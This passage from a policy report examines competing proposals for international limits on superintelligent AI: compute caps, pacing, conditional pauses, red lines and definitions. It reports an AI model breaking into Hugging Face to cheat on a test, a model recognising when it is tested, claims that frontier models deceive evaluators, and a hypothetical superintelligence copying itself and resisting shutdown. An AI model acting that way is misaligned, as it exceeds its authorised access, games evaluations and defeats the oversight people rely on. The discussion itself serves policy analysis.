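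The claim that nobody can predict a new model's abilities is well supported for models larger than any yet built, but weaker for sizes that developers have already tried. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, and none was a superintelligence. Uncertainty about larger models is a good reason to stop at the size of the largest existing training runs, but it doesn't by itself explain why a ban should limit new models to a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

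Better algorithms must be the reason the cap is so low. A run as large as GPT-4's that used the methods of 2030 might produce something far more capable than GPT-4. The low cap leaves a margin for algorithmic progress, both before the treaty takes effect and from research that continues despite it. But a factor of 20 covers less than three years of unrestricted progress, and the halt might last for decades. The restrictions on research would have to prevent most algorithmic progress, or the agency would have to keep lowering the cap.

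Another reason for a wide margin is that the danger may begin before superintelligence does. The drafters want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research, because such an AI might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. Once such an AI existed, inspectors would have to check what every powerful model was being used for as well as what developers were training, which the drafters expect to be much harder.

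The November draft supplies some of the argument for choosing a treaty that Barrett and colleagues found missing from the book. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. If the aim is to stop everyone, these figures support a global agreement over a national ban, but they don't show that stopping everyone is better than making AI safer as it develops. The drafters reject that alternative mainly because they think alignment research is too immature, so their case for the treaty depends on their pessimism about alignment.

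They argue for acting soon because delay makes a treaty harder to enforce. AI chips will spread to more places, governments may build secret data centres, and models may appear that are dangerous simply to run. These are reasons to start monitoring chips early, but they don't show that the full halt has to begin at the same time. The draft itself describes a possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, moves to sharing information about large training runs, and only later sets binding limits. The annotations on the book's website advise against taking smaller steps first, because the situation may not become any clearer before it is too late.

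Barrett and colleagues also considered how easily a government could reverse a wrong decision. A government that refused to sign could sign later, but MIRI fears that somebody would already have built a superintelligence by then. One that signed could withdraw and resume development, but under the November draft it would first lose the hardware it needed to resume.

### The charge of overbreadth

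The fifth step is the hardest to defend, because the treaty would restrict a lot of AI that nobody thinks could end the world. Scher and colleagues raise this objection themselves, writing that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their restrictions must be "somewhat broad within AI".

Much of the burden would fall on ordinary researchers. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s, according to MIRI, so a laboratory that wanted to expand would have to move its chips into a monitored facility. Its scientists would need permission from two governments, at least one of them foreign, for any run above 10²² FLOP. A computer scientist who found a much cheaper way to train general-purpose models might be unable to publish it or teach it to students. Chip designers could lose much of their field, since their work is to make AI chips faster or more efficient.

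Scher and colleagues reply that a narrower rule would fail. AI improves through more compute and through better algorithms, so a treaty that limited only one would let progress continue through the other. They add that people could lawfully keep using existing models, and that owners of large clusters would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as many customers of cloud companies already do. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, and the agency could allow some projects, such as self-driving cars, to exceed the 10²⁴ cap.

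The reply is convincing for scientists who apply existing methods to a particular problem, but less so for those who develop new methods, because a technique that trains a medical model more efficiently may do the same for a general-purpose model. The agency would decide such cases one at a time and could redraw the boundary later, so researchers might avoid lawful work near it.

Some of the treaty's extra breadth could count in its favour. Barrett and colleagues criticise the book's argument for overlooking catastrophes that AI could cause without being superintelligent. A halt to more capable models would also reduce several of those dangers, including new biological weapons and sudden mass unemployment. MIRI hopes to win support from people who worry about these dangers but not about misalignment. However, a government that wanted only to prevent superintelligence would still be agreeing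 to much more than that.

The drafters admit that a government might abuse the treaty's system for gathering AI chips into a few places and tracking researchers. They answer that an unrestrained race could be worse, because an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison depends on superintelligence being close. If it were decades away even without the treaty, people would live under surveillance that had not protected them from that danger.

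The restrictions could also delay the end of the halt. Barrett and colleagues note that the book assumes current training methods and leaves out alternatives that might produce safer, aligned systems. The November draft could restrict research on such an alternative if it also made general-purpose models much more capable. Alignment researchers could study existing models, but nobody could ordinarily train a more capable one to test whether their methods still worked on it, which is the evidence a scientific consensus would most need. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues propose could provide this evidence by training such models under supervision, but they leave open who would run it and when it could begin.

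## The case for limits that rise as safety is demonstrated

A middle option between ControlAI's ban and MIRI's halt would set several capability thresholds instead of one. Developers could cross each threshold once they showed that their safeguards were adequate for the models beyond it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published versions of this idea on 30 November 2026.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose two principles in the company's statement. The first would limit how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds. Any developer with good enough evidence could proceed under the second principle, but the first would restrict even a perfectly aligned model.

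OpenAI would raise the ceiling as confidence in safety techniques grew, and also "as human capabilities grow". The second condition could mean unaided human intelligence, which changes so slowly that the condition would hardly ever apply. It could also mean the capabilities of people working with AI tools, in which case every new model would make its users more capable and so raise the limit on the next one.

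OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, because it says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. A developer could meet such a criterion without being able to vouch for the model's goals, as long as its staff could anticipate problems and intervene. This would be stricter than a narrow treaty if the threshold were below superintelligence, because it would restrict models that the treaty doesn't cover. At superintelligence it might be looser, since a monitorable model could go ahead although nobody had verified its alignment.

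OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It proposes no values, so a reader can't tell whether the first threshold lies above or below the models now on sale. The company leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't name a body that could decide on society's behalf. The Greek technology site Infocom points out that OpenAI also doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments might play. Such details would make up most of a treaty's text, and Altman accepts that they will matter a lot, calling the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026).

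### Why a perfectly aligned system might still escape control

Altman and Brockman want a ceiling because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if it is perfectly aligned. If they are right, a narrow treaty has the wrong exemption, because people could lose control even of a superintelligence with verified alignment. They don't spell the argument out, but it seems to run like this:

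1. People control a system only if they can notice when it is doing something they would reject, and can then stop or redirect it.
2. They can't notice this unless they understand roughly what the system is doing and what will follow from it.
3. People could not understand the actions of a system vastly more intelligent than they are.
4. They would therefore not control it.

None of these steps mentions the system's goals, so proof that the goals are good leaves the conclusion standing.

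One objection is that people often direct experts they don't understand. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still refuse the operation. An aligned system would stop on command and answer questions honestly if its developers wanted it to. People would keep the power to refuse, which may be the only kind of control that matters.

But a patient who refuses an operation usually has grounds for it, such as a second opinion or the surgeon's record. People with a veto over an AI's plan that no human understood would have little idea when to use it. No human could give a second opinion on the plan, and if another AI gave one, people would have to trust that AI on the same terms.

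Human intentions also don't cover every decision an aligned superintelligence would have to make. Suppose a government asks one to redesign the country's energy supply. Ministers have views about prices and blackouts, but none about the thousands of side effects they have never imagined, so the system must settle those itself. A system only somewhat cleverer than the ministers can put the main choices before them, but if it is vastly cleverer, even its summary of the choices involves judgements they can't check. They could end up with an energy supply that follows all their instructions but that they did not, in any real sense, choose.

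The strength of this argument depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. If it means doing what developers or users intend, a system could be verified as aligned and still leave people uninformed or unable to decide. A stricter definition could require a system to keep people informed and able to decide, in which case a system beyond their understanding would fail the alignment test. A treaty's drafters could either add a ceiling or tighten the test, though a tighter test would make the unsolved problem of verification harder.

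OpenAI's argument doesn't justify forbidding every superintelligence. It concerns systems *vastly* beyond human understanding, and a system slightly better than people at everything might still be able to explain itself to them. The essay Keep the Future Human makes the stronger claim that superintelligence would not be controllable, and proposes global limits on the computing power used to train and run AI. OpenAI's weaker claim supports a capability limit somewhere above human level. Developers would have to find the right limit by trial and error, and they might learn that a system was beyond control only after building it.

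### Amodei's plan for pacing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety before advancing, with no upper limit on how capable their systems may become. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

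"Pacing", as he uses the word, doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
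- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little relevant behavior to study. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, and he believes an extra year or two spent doing so could greatly reduce the risk. This is a strong argument for limits that rise, and against a cap like MIRI's. However, it sets no point at which to stop, because researchers will always be able to learn something from a stronger model that they can't learn from the present one.

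NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints Amodei has in mind. A model that reached a defined capability threshold could not be developed further or deployed until there was evidence that it had specific safety properties. He also considered limits on training hardware and on the use of AI to improve AI, but thinks companies could evade those more easily. For international agreements he suggests four tiers: bans on uses such as developing biological weapons, compulsory safety assessments before release, limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and eventually restrictions on the overall pace of AI development. He expects states to agree on dangerous uses and safety tests more readily than on a global slowdown. A treaty covering only superintelligent systems would leave out the tiers he expects states to accept most readily and start with something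 close to the hardest to agree on.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for legislation, which would apply only to the leading developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, on the pattern of bank supervision. The other two principles concern speed:

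- For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Unlike the threshold rule, which depends on evidence, the waiting period would end on schedule unless the agency stepped in, even if researchers had learned nothing from it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the wait is also too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he says the rules would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of AI that builds its successors unaided. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a longer wait, perhaps nine months, before companies use a model for AI research.

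Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds and would leave them to the agency. In June, Anthropic had proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Quartz (2026) reports that the rules would apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on research. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause systems above the same compute threshold, but Anthropic would use it only to determine whose models need independent tests. A model above the threshold could still be sold unless the government blocked or deterred its deployment, using a new power that Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also requests.

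Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. A treaty that bound China would largely remove that worry, provided that other states could detect cheating. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build the technology safely, or would realise it if it couldn't. The case for rising limits depends heavily on that belief, because gates that no developer could honestly pass would amount to a ban.

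### A pause that waits for a finding of danger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, has proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. States would commit in advance to pause development if evaluators they had agreed on found a danger, but development could continue until then.

Governments might find this treaty easier to sign than a ban, because they would only have to agree on whose judgement to accept, not on how dangerous AI is. A government that thought the danger was remote could join, expecting that the pause would never come.

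The drawback of a conditional treaty is that it shifts the burden of proof. It lets a developer continue until somebody demonstrates danger, whereas OpenAI's safeguards rule makes a developer wait if it can't demonstrate safety. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The testers' answer would not have satisfied a rule that required proof of safety, but it would not have triggered a conditional pause either, because they had not found a danger.

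Drafters could let an inconclusive result trigger the pause, but the treaty would then be much closer to a ban. MIRI objects to testing finished models because the results may come too late, and that objection applies here as well.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues suggest a milder arrangement of the same kind for the United States. The government would first set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers exceeded one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The policy should also avoid putting cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. They aren't certain that even this would do more good than harm, so they recommend preparing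 the policy before deciding whether to use it.

### Liu Chong's response levels

Liu Chong, of the Chinese think tank CICIR (the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations), argues that no single threshold can permanently separate safe technology from unsafe. Liu would instead use graded response levels, so that governments could respond more strongly as the danger increased.

A fixed limit goes out of date. Better algorithms weaken any constant compute cap, and defences change too. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before engineers have repaired them, so the same model could later move to a lower level without any change in its abilities. MIRI's agency could revise its limits for such reasons, but at any moment a training run would still be either lawful or unlawful.

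A misplaced boundary does less damage if a treaty has several levels of restriction. A developer placed at the wrong level might face an unnecessary inspection or avoid a necessary one. With a single threshold, the same error would wrongly prohibit the developer's work or leave it unrestricted. States could also begin with light obligations, such as the incident hotline that the United States and China have discussed.

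At the highest level, however, the response presumably has to be a halt, and governments must still decide what puts a system there. That is the narrow treaty's hardest question, and Liu's scheme adds easier ones without removing it. The scheme also works only if danger rises slowly enough for governments to move from one level to the next.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt that other states would have time to catch a violator. Better models help researchers build their successors faster, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of a dangerous capability should take less time than going from 60 to 80. The higher the permitted level, the less time other states would have. There is some evidence of this acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models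 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

### Whether competition would set the pace

Advocates of prohibition suspect that developers would push the limits upward whether or not safety had improved. Sanders compares pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff, when the driver should brake instead.

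Companies' behaviour gives this some support. Rodriguez points out that a developer that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week, so none wants to slow down first. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety rules so that it could weaken its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories described the same pressure in an open letter, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). They added that countries face it too, and that the world lacks the tools to pace development deliberately.

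Anthropic's delay is evidence that a company can sometimes slow down regardless. On 30 November Amodei announced that the first stage of training for its next model would start in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment, and that he would extend the delay if progress was too slow. He said no particular incident prompted it. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so the delay doesn't seem to have put investors off, although *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that index funds also had to buy the stock. The post mainly objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check the new one. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October. Even if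 the delay was genuine, Anthropic chose its length and will decide when to end it.

Supporters of rising limits reply that companies race because no rule binds them all. OpenAI wants shared standards so that a company no longer loses its position by being cautious, and says that its own pause in September did hurt it competitively. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports Amodei's concession that voluntary action will not be enough. He wants the requirements to bind every frontier developer. Supporters could add that competition also threatens a ban, because any company or country outside it would gain by continuing development.

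That answers the objection for companies under one government, if the government writes the rules and enforces them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that AI companies should police themselves and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race he wants to slow. Lobbying could also weaken the law before it passes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He wants to see whether the company supports a strong bill.

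Even an independent regulator might let unsafe models through. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists don't know how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies could continue as before "with a stamp of approval". This objection is strongest if regulators treat an inconclusive test as a pass. If they treated it as a failure, development would stop while scientists lacked a reliable test, as it would under a ban.

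No regulator has authority over competing states, so a treaty with rising limits would require governments themselves to judge the safety evidence at every threshold. The leading state would have the most to gain from a decision to raise the limit. A ban would avoid these repeated decisions, but governments would have to keep to it for as long as the danger lasted, and an impatient government would have no lawful way to move ahead.

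## The case against making superintelligence a treaty category

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and leading neural network researcher, thinks it is far too early for governments to plan for superintelligence. ControlAI, MIRI and the laboratories all think governments should plan for it now, though they disagree about where limits on AI should begin. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about AI's social and economic impact, thinks Miotti and his allies have misunderstood the danger and ignored the downsides of a ban. Other critics would regulate what AI systems do, because inspectors can observe a system's actions more easily than they can measure its intelligence.

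### Jet engines in 1920

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a slide in which LeCun compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939. A regulator in 1920 would have had to write rules for an engine nobody had built, and would probably have based them on propeller planes. Gizmodo reported that LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, used a similar comparison to argue against regulating AI at all.

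The comparison works only if today's models are not an early form of superintelligence. LeCun argues that they aren't. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that language models handle language well enough to "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He thinks machines will need a different design to reach human-like intelligence. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says the design should include a world model learned from sensory input such as video, a consistent memory, and the ability to plan.

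A world model is an internal picture of how things behave that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. The picture can be quite rough. For example, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss neural networks that predict the lift and drag on an object without simulating the air around it in detail. If LeCun is right that language models lack such a picture, training them on more text won't make them superintelligent, and a treaty that capped their training would restrict the wrong systems.

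LeCun also expects safety to come from ordinary engineering. In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he says nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it. He expects AI developers to proceed just as gradually.

LeCun accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". According to the forum post, he also agrees that the current kind of language model can't be controlled, but thinks it is too weak for this to matter. He therefore disagrees with Miotti mostly about timing.

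If the treaty really were narrow, signing it too early would do little harm. A ban on jet engines signed in 1920 would not have affected airlines for almost twenty years, and a ban on superintelligence would have just as little effect if the technology were that far away. The timing objection is much stronger against MIRI's draft, which could restrict the research into new kinds of AI that LeCun considers necessary. It also has some force against ControlAI's rules on precursor skills. Even a treaty with no immediate effect has a drawback, because its definition might fit the eventual technology badly.

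The comparison with jets also depends on engineers being able to survive their failures and learn from them. A test pilot may die in a crash, but designers can use the wreckage to fix the next aircraft. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a failure in testing can spread beyond the laboratory. If a superintelligence escaped in the same way, its developers might not get the chance to fix the problem in a later system.

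That break-in is also evidence against LeCun's view that language models are too weak to threaten anyone. Further evidence comes from Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found more than 10,000 severe software flaws within hours. Kaplan suspects that many of these were the same flaw in different forms, but even a much smaller number would be useful to an attacker. Both cases involved finding and testing ways into real software, which takes more than the ability to write fluently.

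These results don't show that LeCun is wrong about superintelligence. The models worked entirely inside computers, where a system can try thousands of actions and quickly learn which ones worked. A robot in a kitchen or laboratory can't do that, so strong results in software are weak evidence that language models can acquire the understanding of the physical world that LeCun finds missing. But a system might be able to overpower people without matching them in every domain, so he could be right that language models will never become superintelligent and still be wrong that it is too early for restrictions. Language models might also help researchers invent the design he has in mind, since they already seem to be speeding up work at Anthropic.

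### The catastrophes a superintelligence might prevent

In July 2026, Persuasion published Kaplan's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty in the same magazine. Kaplan argues that a ban could deprive people of the tools they need to survive. He says the usual warning becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". Somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but the same AI might develop a vaccine against it, or even one that works against all such viruses. He adds that advanced AI might also avert asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and mass starvation.

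He points to benefits people can already see. More than a million people die in road accidents every year, and he believes self-driving vehicles could cut the economic and social toll by 80 to 90 per cent. Colleagues across Stanford, from physicists to historians, tell him AI is transforming their fields.

Kaplan himself credits that research boom to "merely the current early wave of AI systems". A narrow treaty would not restrict those systems or self-driving cars, so his examples count against a ban only if it also covers ordinary AI, which he thinks it must. Because no test separates superintelligence from other AI, or research aimed at it from other research, he argues that an effective ban would have to stop all related work and take the most advanced models off the market.

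Supporters of a ban still have to account for the benefits that only a superintelligence could bring. On extinction risk alone, the ban is worthwhile if, while it is in force, a superintelligence would add more risk than it removed. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation is very unlikely to arrive in the next few decades. An engineered pandemic is a more serious possibility, but ordinary AI can help with vaccines. Kaplan's list alone is therefore a weak reason to accept even a modest chance that superintelligence would kill everyone.

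The objection that people would die of ordinary causes during a delay is harder to dismiss. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A one-year delay that lowered the risk by one point would therefore save more lives than it lost. A 30-year ban would mean 1.8 billion more deaths, so it would need to lower the risk by more than 22.5 points.

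On these assumptions, someone who put the total risk at 10 per cent should support a short ban that removed most of that risk and reject a 30-year one. But few people expect superintelligence to abolish death, and the calculation leaves out future generations, who will exist only if humanity avoids extinction. Both points favour a longer ban. The calculation still shows why the length of a ban matters, and why the Sanders-Casar bill's permanent ban is harder to defend than the Statement's conditional one.

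Kaplan's deeper objection is that there is no danger to weigh against these benefits, because computers have no goals of their own. He was writing the day after news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Hugging Face. He notes that OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to look for complex ways to attack software. The model broke in to cheat on a test, finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan takes this as proof that the model wanted nothing for itself.

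But nobody had told it to attack Hugging Face. A system that carries out its assigned task by means its developers would have forbidden is misaligned, whether or not it has goals of its own. Kaplan calls any failure to carry out people's intentions a "bug". Such a bug in a system able to overpower its makers is what Miotti fears.

Kaplan also doubts that AI could keep improving itself without limit. He gives the example of a web browser whose loading time falls from ten seconds to one second, then to a tenth of a second, but which can never load a page before somebody asks for it. AI presumably has a limit too, but the example gives no reason to think that the limit is near human ability.

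He would counter malevolent AI with benevolent AI, supported by regulation that promotes good uses and suppresses harmful ones. He thinks Mythos could probably repair software flaws almost as quickly as it found them. This defence works when the defenders have time, because somebody has to install each repair, and a vaccine has to reach billions of people while the virus spreads by itself. The defending AI would also have to be reliable, so a government that relied on a superintelligence for protection would still need a way to verify the system's alignment.

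### How to write a rule about behaviour

Kaplan wants to limit "what we are permitted to do with AI", and many people who take the danger far more seriously have made similar proposals. In September 2025 politicians, scientists and other public figures issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have now signed it. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both this and the Statement on Superintelligence, so they evidently see red lines as compatible with a ban. A government that dislikes the concept of superintelligence could support red lines instead.

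The main attraction of red lines on AI behaviour is that people can see when a system crosses one. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, the company detected the intruder without having to decide how intelligent it was. A rule against unauthorised break-ins would have applied to those models, unlike a treaty that covers only superintelligent systems.

The Call leaves the choice of red lines to governments. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, suggest examples on the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. Some concern uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and would bind the people in charge, while others concern the behaviour of the system itself.

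Russell and eight colleagues explain in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that a rule about behaviour applies even when the behaviour would help with a legitimate request. For example, an assistant must not spy on somebody through a webcam, even if that is the quickest way to answer its user's question. They recommend prohibiting behaviour that is clearly defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable, and wrong everywhere.

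Self-replication is a good candidate. Chinese and American scientists had already put it on the list in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a meeting in Beijing. A treaty article based on Russell and his colleagues' suggestions might have these parts:

- **The act.** No AI system may copy itself to another computer, or start another copy of itself, without explicit permission from a responsible person.
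- **Before release.** The developer must present a safety case showing that the system won't do this, and add safeguards in case the argument is wrong.
- **During use.** The operator must monitor the system and be able to shut it down automatically.
- **After a violation.** The developer or operator faces fines or liability.

Even this rule needs careful drafting. Cloud companies routinely start extra copies of a model when demand rises, so "permission" must include standing instructions but exclude an AI agent authorising itself. Other behaviours are much harder to define. Russell and his colleagues admit that it is hard to say what counts as advising on weapons of mass destruction, because the value of advice depends on what the user already knows. Participants in a workshop described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) wanted red lines on manipulation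 through persuasion and personalised targeting, but advertisers and political campaigns also use these techniques.

States may also reject a rule even when they could observe violations. Diplomats have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control for about 14 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, and that campaigners blamed military powers including Russia and the United States. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but that promise did not require either country to give up a weapon it wanted.

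### If the first violation cannot be undone

A rule about behaviour may also take effect too late. Suppose a superintelligence copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world and then resisted removal. It would clearly have broken the rule, but a fine would be useless and a shutdown might be impossible. Russell and his colleagues accept that penalties after the event may not be enough for the most dangerous systems.

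Supporters can reply that weaker systems will probably break the rules first, while people can still recover. The Hugging Face break-in was one such warning, and a treaty could require developers to stop and investigate after each incident. That would help if stronger models failed in similar ways and governments responded quickly. But Bengio told a UN meeting in July 2026 that frontier models can deceive people and recognise tests, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*. Such a model might give no warning until it was powerful enough to succeed.

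Another answer is to forbid the ability as well as the act. The World Economic Forum essay would prohibit systems from copying themselves without human direction. CeSIA and The Future Society suggest prohibiting the development of any system *capable of* replicating or significantly improving itself without permission. This rule could stop a developer before anything went wrong. But an ability, unlike a break-in, doesn't leave traces on a server, so inspectors would have to test for it, and the rule would become another capability threshold. CeSIA and The Future Society also suggest banning systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them, which comes close to Miotti's definition of superintelligence.

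A safety case could allow some of these systems to go ahead, but the developer would have to show that a model would not misbehave before anyone had seen it in use. That means verifying alignment one behaviour at a time, which should be easier than proving that a system is aligned in general. For a superintelligence, though, the treaty's drafters would have to foresee every dangerous thing it might do, and Russell and his colleagues don't claim that their list is complete.

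The campaign itself has moved towards capability limits. A year after the Call, its organisers and other groups issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that improves itself, until developers can do it safely. The limit would use a common threshold that independent experts verify. They complain that companies now set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them.

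That same week, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, asked UN members to explore an institution that would bring states together when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and the request did not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

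By early December 2026, weeks before the Call's deadline, governments had not agreed on the red lines it sought. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just asked them to develop a framework within the next year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next UN dialogue on governing AI is due in May 2027.

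## Whether "smarter than humans in every domain" can be a legal definition

A ban on superintelligence must define the systems it covers in terms that an inspector or a court can apply. The usual short description, AI that is smarter than humans in every domain, does not specify which humans, what counts as a domain, or how much smarter the AI must be. Existing definitions differ so much on these points that the same system can be superintelligent, and therefore banned, under one but not another.

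### Six definitions side by side

This report has already mentioned the definitions of superintelligence from Bostrom, the British bill and MIRI's draft. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, contains another. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale, "Levels of AGI", puts superintelligence at the top. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence rather than superintelligence, but it does more than most to make "as clever as a human" testable.

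| Definition | Compared with | Domains | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | "Humans", not specified | Virtually all that are of interest | Greatly exceeds |
| "Levels of AGI", top level | Every individual human | A wide range of mental tasks | Any |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, on AGI | One well-educated adult | Ten, all of them | Matches or exceeds |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | "Human" performance, not specified | Most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds |
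| ControlAI's British bill | The armed forces, government, intelligence services and police | None listed | Enough to cause serious damage to national security |
| Scher and colleagues' draft for MIRI | Humanity as a whole | None listed | Enough to destroy it |

"Humans" could mean an average person, the best expert or everyone working together. The scale in "Levels of AGI" is more exact. Its top level requires a system to outperform "100% of humans", as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). The level below requires it to reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). An inspector could estimate the 99th percentile by testing a few thousand skilled people. To establish that a system outperforms everyone, the inspector would have to find the best person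 in the world at each task, who is unknown outside chess and a few other ranked pursuits.

Organisations can do things that even the best individual cannot, such as run a particle accelerator, which takes thousands of physicists and engineers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also written mostly at Google DeepMind, describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. That is a much higher bar than the company's 2023 scale. *Keep the Future Human* sets a similar bar, describing intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can perform, but adds that such a system is "by definition unpredictable by us". If so, an inspector could not draw up a list of those feats to test for.

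Hendrycks and colleagues choose an easier comparison, a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI. They gave GPT-4 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. Treaty drafters could use the same ten domains but compare systems with the best expert in each.

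The scoring would need more work before governments could rely on it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand and accept that different graders may reach different totals. Researchers can tolerate this variation, but two governments could each produce a score that suited them. The sample questions are also specific to English, so a Chinese delegation could object to them.

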